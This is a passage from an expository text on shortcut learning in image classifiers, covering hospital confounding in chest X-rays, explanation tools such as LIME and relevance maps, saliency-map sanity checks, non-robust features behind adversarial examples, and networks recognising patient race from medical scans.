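| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Every imbalance between the hospitals raised the AUC on familiar hospitals and lowered it in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the individual figures in the last column are uncertain; the confidence interval for the first row runs from 0.552 to 0.730. But the direction is the same in all four unbalanced groups, and the researchers had controlled the imbalance themselves.

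### COVID-19 and perfect confounding

When a disease is new, the source of an image can match the diagnosis perfectly. Early in the pandemic, some researchers took all their COVID-19 images from one collection and all their other images from another. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) calls this worst-case confounding, because a network can succeed by recognising the collection without learning anything about the disease. Testing the network on held-out images from the same collections would not reveal this.

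Alex DeGrave and Joseph Janizek, with their adviser Su-In Lee, built a network to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, representative of those in dozens of published studies. To allow for chance in training, they made small changes to it and audited hundreds of versions. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that performance dropped on new datasets and arrows on the X-rays were among the suspected cues.

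### Why training favours the cue

A network starts with random weights, and training changes them in many small steps. At each step, every example pushes the weights in the direction that makes its correct label more probable. With the usual training objective, the strength of this push on the network's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network currently gives the correct label.

At the start of training, p is about 0.5 for every image, so all images push the weights about equally hard, and the weights grow fastest for features on which those pushes agree. A metal token is bright, has a fixed shape and usually appears near a corner, while the signs of pneumonia are fainter and vary from patient to patient. Zech and colleagues add that developers often shrink X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels to fit standard networks, which removes some of the useful detail in the lungs.

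Once the network relies on the token, the pushes weaken. Suppose the cue matches the correct label in all but a share λ of the images, and the network has learned the cue and nothing else. It gives a probability of 1 − λ to whichever label the cue indicates. An image where the cue matches then pushes with strength λ, and an exception pushes with strength 1 − λ:

average push = (1 − λ) · λ + λ · (1 − λ) = 2λ(1 − λ)

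If 1% of the images break the pattern, the average push is about 0.02, 25 times weaker than at the start. Half of it comes from these exceptions, so even a few can have a large effect on training. If the cue is perfect, as in the worst COVID-19 datasets, the push approaches zero and training stops before the network learns to use the lungs.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a version of this argument. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the step-by-step training method just described. In the paper's model, each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The correct label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label, because each of its values occurs equally often with both labels. The third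 number is the cue, which equals the label except in a share λ of cases. The remaining numbers are noise.

Early in training, the cue has a large advantage. The average of the label times x₃ is 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 if 10% of the cases are exceptions, while the same average for x₁ or x₂ is zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the weights on the cue grow exponentially, and that this growth then suppresses learning of the XOR rule. If the cue is strong enough, the trained network gets almost every case right where the cue matches the label and almost every case wrong where it doesn't. This happens even with about as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR without the cue.

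The proof applies only to two-layer networks and to inputs far simpler than an X-ray. It also requires the share of exceptions to shrink toward zero as the inputs get longer, which is closer to the COVID-19 datasets than to Zech's hospitals. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions stays fixed, the network eventually learns XOR as well as the cue, but keeps the cue in a separate part. Zech's results fit this second case, since the network trained on both hospitals had clearly learned something about lungs.

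In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) investigated which layers of larger networks are responsible for shortcuts. In one experiment, they added a handwritten digit to the upper left corner of small photographs and matched the digit to the photograph's category in at least 15 of every 16 training images. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on images with matching digits and others on images with random digits, which don't help predict the category.

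Suppose the early blocks come from a network trained with matching digits, and the later blocks are then trained with random digits. If this combination still makes more errors than a network trained entirely with random digits, the early blocks have lost information about the objects in the photographs. The reverse combination shows how much the early blocks help the later ones use the digit.

No single block accounted for the shortcut. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the cue, and the deep layers by losing the object's features. Tsoy and Konstantinov found the same general pattern with birds on matching backgrounds and with faces whose hair colour correlated with gender, but the details varied considerably between datasets and types of network. They conclude that a repair aimed at particular layers would have to be tailored to the dataset and network. None of their images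 were medical, and they knew each cue in advance, which hospitals usually don't.

### The best model on average

In comparisons across datasets, models that rank high in one setting usually rank high in another, a pattern called accuracy-on-the-line. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern can result from averaging over very different cases, so it does not establish that more accurate models rely less on shortcuts.

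MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, gives a range of 6 to 75% of the new data.

A model can be the worst for most patients and still look good on average. Suppose a second hospital has 1,000 patients. Model A is right for 80% of one group of 750 and for 98% of the other 250, a total of 845. Model B is right for 82% of the first group and 88% of the second, a total of 835. Anyone who compares only the totals would choose A, although it is worse for three quarters of the patients. But it is only two percentage points worse for them. We can't tell from a model's rank in a group how many extra patients receive a wrong diagnosis.

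To find such groups, Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from a first setting and applied them to a second. His algorithm, OODSelect, searches the second setting for examples on which the models that did better in the first do worse. Such a search tends to find some reversals, and these could simply be cases that are hard to classify, so the team separated out the examples that models most often got wrong. Some of the failures also affected recognisable groups of patients. Chest X-ray models that performed better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, and on those with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

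### Testing group by group

An evaluator with data from a second hospital should therefore calculate results for each kind of patient, department and machine, as well as for the whole hospital. Each group needs enough sick patients to give a reasonably precise result. If a model catches 80% of 39 pneumonia cases, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. With 10 cases, it is about 25 points.

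Testing by patient group matters most for cues that are the same at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is much easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A network that detects drains could do well at any hospital and still miss patients in the emergency department who don't have one yet. As with asthma in the pneumonia records, the data describe patients whom doctors had already treated. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) examined two large collections of chest X-rays and found that performance fell when the researchers excluded images with drains.

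Evaluators can also cover part of the image and see whether the network still works. If it can diagnose a lung disease with the lungs hidden, it is using something else. *Mask of Truth* compared AUCs under different masks and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but no sign of them in eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. The glaucoma model could still be using a shortcut, because a network can use the wrong feature within the right region.

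### Why removing one cue may leave others

The Dartmouth researchers tried to remove information about the site and the machine from their knee X-rays, but Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that this was only marginally successful. Hill says that a network prevented from learning one cue will learn another that it had previously ignored. The calculation of the average push explains why. While the first cue is available, it leaves little error for the others to correct. When it is removed, the errors return, and the network learns the next easiest cue. On Zech's chest X-rays, covering the metal token would still leave dozens of regions that identify the hospital.

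Balancing the training data, by contrast, leaves the hospital identifiable but makes it useless for predicting pneumonia. In Zech's balanced group, the AUC was almost the same inside and outside the training hospitals.

However, balancing only deals with the cues somebody chose to balance. Suppose two hospitals both have a pneumonia rate of 5%, but at each, half the X-rays come from portable machines, with a rate of 9%, and half from fixed machines, with a rate of 1%. Sorting the images by machine type alone would still give an AUC of 0.71. Testing at a third hospital might not reveal that a model relies on machine type, since doctors there would probably also use portable machines for the sickest patients.

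Some leftover cues predict too little to be worth balancing. Among Mount Sinai's portable X-rays, the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. But 93% of these images came from the wards, so predicting pneumonia from the department alone gives an AUC of only about 0.51. Developers can do this calculation for any recorded cue before discarding data to balance it.

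A paired-input test is more direct for cues that are visible in the image. It changes one detail, keeps the rest fixed and compares the outputs. *RoentMod* describes a model that edits chest X-rays so that researchers can use such tests to find and correct shortcuts. Someone still has to decide which detail to change, and an edit may alter more than intended.

Some shortcuts may also come from outside the hospital's own data. Developers increasingly adapt a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of images. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that shortcuts in such a network can carry over to many of the tasks it is adapted for, so balanced local data do not guarantee a model without them.

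## Huskies and wolves: do explanation tools expose a bad rule?

Evaluators can cover a metal token or balance the data from two hospitals only after someone suspects that the model relies on the token or the hospital. Explanation tools are meant to help people spot such cues by showing which parts of an input influenced a model's prediction. In the best-known demonstration, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photos.

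### Ten photographs and 27 students

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether people could recognise that it was bad. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. A neural network that Google had already trained on other images converted each photograph into a list of numbers, and a logistic regression learned to tell wolves from huskies using those numbers. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

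The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations highlighting the regions that counted towards each answer, and answered the questions again. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background, with the majority view deciding each case.

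| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least one of the three students who still trusted the classifier had named snow, since only two students had not.

The explanations probably helped, but there was no control group that looked at the photographs twice without them, so part of the change may have come from the second look. The task also suited the tool, because snow is easy to name and fills a region that an explanation can highlight, and the ten photographs included both kinds of mistake. Almost half the students named snow from the photographs alone.

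Later accounts often leave out that the researchers planted the rule. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes the case as a Google network's reliance on snow, although that network only supplied the classifier's inputs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists it among common spurious correlations in image classification. Even Singh, one of the experimenters, presents the snow as a surprise in his lecture slides, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, after the line "Only 1 mistake!" The original paper states clearly that the bad training was intentional. The experiment therefore provides evidence about whether people can spot a bad rule, but not about how often training produces one.

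In an older story, an army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs, but the network learns to recognize the weather instead, because the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. The details vary between tellings, and nobody has traced the story to a documented experiment, so it is not evidence that such a failure happened, although one is possible.

Ribeiro and colleagues did find a shortcut they had not planted. A classifier separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanations gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, accuracy was only 57.3%. After the researchers removed many such words and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the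 held-out posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Crowd workers without machine learning expertise were good at picking the better classifier from side-by-side explanations, although the worse one had higher held-out accuracy.

### How LIME builds an explanation

The tool in these experiments is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It needs only a model's outputs, so it works with any classifier. For a photograph, LIME first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and records the probability of "wolf" that the classifier gives for every copy. Copies close to the original count for more. The weight of a copy z of the photograph x is

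π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where D is the distance between the two and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. Finally, LIME fits a linear model g, which adds up one number for each patch that is present. It chooses the numbers that minimise the weighted squared error:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for the copy, and z′ records which patches the copy still has. A limit on the number of patches in g keeps the explanation short.

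Suppose a photograph has only two patches, the animal and the snow. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 90% for the whole picture, 85% without the animal, 20% without the snow and 15% without either. A linear model fits these numbers exactly, with a constant of 0.15, a weight of 0.70 for the snow and a weight of 0.05 for the animal.

The result is less clear when one patch can substitute for another. Suppose there is snow on both sides of the animal, and either side is enough for the classifier. The probability is 10% if both sides are grey and 90% otherwise. If all copies count equally, each side gets 0.40. If D is the number of grey patches and σ is 1, the copy with both sides grey hardly counts, and each side gets about 0.05. The second setting makes the snow appear almost irrelevant, even though the classifier and the photograph are the same.

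Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is strongly non-linear near the input, and they suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. They also point out that some reasons don't correspond to any patch of the image. For example, a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro" uses a tint that covers the whole picture.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested it on text classifiers trained to use at most ten features for any review, so the features it should find were known. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of them.

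### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it. In the wolf experiment, the faithful explanation was that the classifier relied on snow, which is an implausible reason for calling an animal a wolf. An explanation that highlighted the animal's muzzle would have been plausible but unfaithful, and might have led more students to trust the classifier. Anyone who chooses an explanation tool because its output looks sensible therefore risks choosing one that hides bad rules.

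Ribeiro and colleagues could judge whether an explanation was faithful because they had planted the rule themselves. For an ordinary network, nobody knows the correct explanation, but researchers can still test a proposed one by changing the input and checking whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies.

### The tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, did this for two image classifiers. To find the important regions, they used relevance maps, which divide a model's score among the pixels. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards. Each neuron j passes its relevance Rⱼ to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

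Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · zᵢⱼ / (sum of all contributions to j)

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' values add up to the model's score.

Both classifiers did well at recognising horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. The other classifier was an older kind of model based on Fisher vectors, which summarise small parts of an image statistically. Its maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a photographer's source tag.

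The researchers then cut the tag out of the photographs, which considerably weakened the older model's "horse" prediction but barely changed the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". These paired-input tests are stronger evidence than the maps because they show the model's reliance on the tag even if the maps are unreliable.

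Inspecting maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a way to group them, called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It shrinks the maps to a common size and links each map to similar ones. Clustering then sorts the maps into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. Large gaps between the eigenvalues, which are numbers computed from the links, indicate well-separated groups, and a person inspects those. The maps for the older model's horse predictions formed four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright photographs, tags in wide photographs, and hurdles and other riding scenery.

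SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound on the horse pictures. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photographs. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they examined maps for all 20 categories by hand. They confirmed the finding by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

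### Maps that barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the map after each step. The weights contain everything the network has learned, so a map that can reveal a bad rule should change. In the other test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its predictions on new images were no better than guessing, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

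Two of the methods passed: the plain gradient, which measures how much the score responds to a small change in each pixel, and GradCAM, which makes coarser maps from a late layer. Guided backpropagation and a combination of it with GradCAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. The outline of a bird seems a sensible reason for the answer "bird", so a viewer could easily accept such a map as an explanation.

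Other methods gave mixed results. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Its maps still showed the bird after several layers had random weights, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that one version of the relevance calculation gives the same result as gradient times input in some common networks, so relevance maps from those networks would share this weakness.

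*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the weight test depend on the images. If a single object dominates a picture, even a random network may produce a map that outlines it. The paper instead uses pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passes the test on these pictures.

Passing the weight test doesn't prove that a map is faithful either. The test shows only that the map depends on the model's weights, and such a map can still highlight the wrong region. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the test on an image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch. The maps change considerably, and the paper concludes that they highlight what the model really uses, but the test result alone doesn't establish that.

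Methods can also disagree about the same network. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained networks to play Breakout, a video game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel at the side so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. As training went on, the relevance maps gave more and more weight to the tunnel, while the gradient maps gave it none. Both can be correct because they measure different things. For example, in a linear model, a feature with a weight of 2 and a value of 0 has a gradient of 2 but contributes nothing to the score.

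### When nobody knows what to look for

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues comes closer to an auditor's situation. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as a cue in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The cue appeared with only one category. They classed a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that category, and as normal if it moved less than 10%.

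The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the cue. On their similarity scale, two random images score close to 0, and anything above 0.75 is high. For hand X-rays with the tag, the four heat map methods averaged between 0.65 and 0.81 when the model relied on the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61 when it ignored the tag. For dogs, the corresponding averages were 0.71 to 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.81. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the model used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. Heat maps also can't highlight the tag if an auditor has only images without it.

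They also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew about the possible cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, cues not mentioned | Model using a cue, cues not mentioned | Model using a cue, cues mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 2 |
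| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led uninformed participants to reject the bad model, and that only the concept test led informed participants to reject it. That test measures how strongly a prediction responds to a concept for which the user supplies examples, so the user has to think of the tag first. The heat map and the concept test did make uninformed participants more hesitant about the bad model than about the normal one. This helps somewhat, but participants can hesitate without having found the cue.

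*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general the negative result is. It argues that some post hoc explanations may detect unknown cues and proposes a score for comparing very different explanation methods on this task.

### From detection to repair

Delzer and Bender tested whether developers can find a cue with SpRAy and then repair the model. They used five image datasets and deliberately made conditions difficult. Most versions had 800 training and 200 validation images. The smallest groups, such as smiling people with a faint watermark, did not follow the usual pairing of cue and label, and each had eight training and two validation images. With two images, measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%, which makes it hard to choose between repaired models.

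The researchers compared three repair methods that use explanations with two that don't. Four of the five need to know which images contain the cue, so they tested these once with the correct labels and once with labels from SpRAy. The explanation-based methods generally did better. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters images until the model changes its answer. A teacher, either a human expert or a reliable model, then checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. Bender helped develop this method, so an independent replication would be useful.

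SpRAy had difficulty with complex cues and with very small groups. One of the datasets, a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, shows why heat maps can be hard to read. The task is to tell early follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells, but growing follicles are usually larger, so a model can use size instead. Both cues are in the same part of the image, so a map that highlights the follicle could mean the model used either one.

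*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) extends the grouping approach to vision transformers, a newer type of image network. For each image, the method compares the audited model's map with maps from two other models. One predicts an attribute suspected of being a shortcut, such as a patient's sex, and the other learns the original task from data balanced for that attribute. After allowing for what the balanced model explains, regions shared by the audited model and the attribute model count as evidence of a shortcut. In each of five datasets, including chest X-rays and skin images, the researchers found several distinct patterns with different error rates. Suppressing the shortcut regions inside the network and amplifying the task regions generally reduced performance gaps between groups. The auditor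 has to name the attribute in advance, so the method can't discover a shortcut that nobody suspected.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black-box models and use interpretable ones instead. Her main argument is that a separate explanation cannot match the original model in every case, because if it did, nobody would need the original. If a simple explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, people in the other 10% may receive a false reason. She also considers the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability largely a myth for data with meaningful columns. For images, she argues that a heat map shows where the evidence lies but not how the model uses it. In her example, a photograph of a husky produces almost the same heat map for "Siberian husky"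 as for "transverse flute".

Ribeiro and colleagues had anticipated part of this debate, writing that interpretable models can be less accurate, flexible or efficient, and that a model with five to ten features is unsuitable for text. They also wanted a tool that works on any model, which matters to an outside auditor who can't replace the model under review.

The pneumonia data support Rudin's position for tabular data, since the additive model was at least as accurate as the less readable tree-based ones. Her proposal is harder to apply to photographs. The husky classifier was a logistic regression, which is normally interpretable, but nobody could interpret its inputs, which were numbers produced by a neural network. A readable model also helps only if someone recognises the bad rule, as the doctors did with asthma.

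Her objection to approximate explanations does not apply to the Ferrari test, which uses no simplified copy of the model. Pasting on the tag and watching the answer change shows directly how the model responds to that picture. Someone has to suspect the tag first, but a heat map can prompt that suspicion even if it is not reliable enough to confirm it.

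## Image patterns that predict but cannot be seen

A heat map can make an auditor suspicious of snow or a source tag because people can see and name both. Image classifiers also use patterns that people cannot see, or can see but cannot interpret. Researchers first found these patterns through adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to change a model's answer. Cameron Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes the best-known case, in which a network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after an alteration too small for people to notice.

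Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the alterations behind such errors change patterns that predict the correct label but that people don't perceive. Many researchers instead attributed the errors to noise that the network had memorised in training.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions cover a task with two categories, whose labels y are +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

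E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over all images. A useful feature is also robust if it still agrees with the label after the most damaging small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature tends to agree with the label, but a small change to the image can remove or reverse that agreement. The researchers specify in advance which changes count as small.

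Suppose that 2,500 pixels vary independently, and that each is on average 0.04 standard deviations brighter than average in cat pictures and 0.04 darker in dog pictures. A guess based on one pixel is right about 51.6% of the time, but a guess based on the sum of all 2,500 is right 97.7% of the time. If someone darkens every pixel in the cat pictures and brightens every pixel in the dog pictures by 0.08 standard deviations, each pixel's average difference is reversed, and the accuracy of the sum drops to 2.3%. In the formulas, the average of y · f(x) goes from 0.89 to −0.89. If a single large difference, such as ear shape, had given the same 97.7% accuracy, a change of 0.08 standard deviations would lower it only to 97.3%.

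Ordinary training rewards both features equally. Pixels in real photographs do not vary independently, so we need experiments to find out whether networks learn anything like the first feature.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and a restricted version of ImageNet. They first trained a network normally. They then chose a target category for each training image and altered the image slightly until the network placed it in that category. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog to a person, but the network classified it as a cat, and the researchers labelled it "cat". Finally, they trained a new network on these altered pictures alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

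| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random target for each image | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one fixed target for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target version is the harder test because, if every dog picture is labeled "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will label normal dogs as cats. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have learned mostly from the small alterations, and the same patterns must also occur in normal photographs of cats.

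In a companion experiment, the researchers rebuilt the images to keep mainly the features used by a network that resists small alterations. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly resistant network. This suggests that a network's vulnerability to small alterations depends partly on the dataset, not only on the training method.

### Leaks, copied answers and bugs

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the online journal Distill, Goh (2019) asked whether the alterations had also added faint traces of visible features. He trained a linear classifier using only robust features. When trained on the random-target images, it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal photographs, so visible features explain part of the result for those images. When trained on the fixed-target images, it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that non-robust features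 plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that case.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, obtained a similar result without altering any images. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, relabelled the 50,000 training photographs with its answers, and kept only the 18,768 it had labelled wrongly. A new network trained on these reached 49.7% accuracy on normal photographs. Wallace attributes this to distillation, in which a second model acquires what the first has learned by training on its answers, including the wrong ones.

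Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this description in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog", and the second network learns about green from that mistake. But the second network could do well on normal photographs only if the features it learned were predictive there. This answers the objection, although Wallace's experiment also shows that learning from wrong labels does not prove that a pattern is invisible, since anyone can see green. The evidence that the patterns are invisible is that the alterations are small.

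*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran searched for alterations that fooled one network while ten others kept giving the right answer. These alterations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but newly trained networks only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard alterations. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment with them, the new network classified 2.5% of normal photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for standard alterations. Engstrom and colleagues agree that these examples do not come from useful features, and had not claimed that all adversarial examples do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both explanations and calls Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights.

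Nakkiran also considers the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. Given a robust feature such as furriness, one can define a second feature that equals furriness on every real photograph but reverses when someone adds a faint pattern that no real photograph contains. The second feature is useful and non-robust, but it adds no information about photographs beyond what furriness provides. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their formulas allow such constructions, but the fixed-target experiment rules them out as an explanation, because a network that learned furriness from those images would have linked it to the wrong category.

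### Confident answers from 5% of the pixels

Pixels can also be visible and still make no sense to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) took CIFAR-10 images and repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal reduced a network's confidence least, until 5% of the pixels remained (about 51 of 1,024). One network classified these scattered pixels with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the full images, and was slightly more confident on average. Four people who tried to classify 100 such images got 19.2% right.

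Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier is highly confident in a category based on parts of an image that mean nothing to people. To check that the networks were not just overconfident about strange inputs, the researchers trained new networks on the dots alone. The new networks classified the dots from test images with 92 to 95% accuracy, which the researchers take as proof that the dots carry valid statistical information about the benchmark.

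The dots can be valid in this sense because the test images, like other held-out data, share any regularity in how people took or chose the training pictures. In ImageNet pictures, the pixels that were enough for a confident answer were often near the edge. For a pizza they showed the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they showed sky.

The accuracies for the new networks probably overstate how much information the dots contain, because the choice of which pixels to keep depended on the original network's answer. If the original network kept pixels on the left for cats and on the right for dogs, a new network could infer the category from the positions alone. Randomly chosen pixels avoid this problem. Networks trained and tested on a random 5% of each image still reached 50 to 54% accuracy, about five times better than guessing.

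The dots also differed between networks. Three other networks, already trained on full images, classified the first network's dots with only 26 to 29% accuracy. Many different sets of pixels are therefore enough for a network to classify an image, and the training data do not determine which set a network will use. Averaging the predictions of several networks increased the number of pixels needed for a confident answer, which Carter and colleagues consider a partial remedy.

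### Self-reported race in medical scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict from scans whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists generally believe that scans do not show this. For Black patients, the AUC for chest X-rays was 0.94 to 0.99 when the test images came from the same source as the training images, and 0.96 to 0.98 when they came from other sources. For mammograms, it was 0.81.

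The researchers then tested possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these alone | 0.61 |
| Disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 0.57 and 0.61 |
| Disease | Use only X-rays with no finding | 0.94 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size combined | Predict race from these without an image | 0.65 |
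| Bone density | Clip the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94 and 0.96 |

Scanner and hospital cues do not seem to explain the result either, because networks trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital still recognised race. The information is also spread across the image, since in most cases networks did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. Networks could still recognise race after the researchers had filtered out everything but fine detail, even though radiologists could not identify the resulting images as X-rays.

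Nobody knows what the networks detect. The researchers rule out proxies in the paper's abstract, but that claim is too strong because they could test only factors that somebody had recorded. In the discussion, they more cautiously accept that a combination of factors may be partly responsible. One result also suggests that disease may contribute. The AUC dropped to 0.75 after training on data with equal disease distribution, and the main text does not explain why.

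The finding does not hold equally well for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race less well and generalised poorly to another institution. Its experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from known confounders. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, without images.

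Gichoya and colleagues write that medical models appear to use their ability to recognise race in ways that lead to different health outcomes. Their experiments do not show this, because they trained networks to predict race and did not measure new disparities in diagnosis. As with the knee X-rays and beer, the ability to detect race is not evidence that a diagnostic model uses it. If a model does use race, removing that information from the images would be very difficult, so the researchers recommend checking performance separately for each racial group.

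### Signals, artefacts and training methods

One can accept all these experiments and still doubt that the patterns are real properties of cats or patients. Buckner argues that a predictive pattern can be signal, noise or an artefact, which arises from the interaction between an input and the method of processing it. For example, a lens flare in a photograph helps to locate the sun, but there was no flare in the scene. However, some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that people miss, so human blindness to a pattern does not show that it is an artefact.

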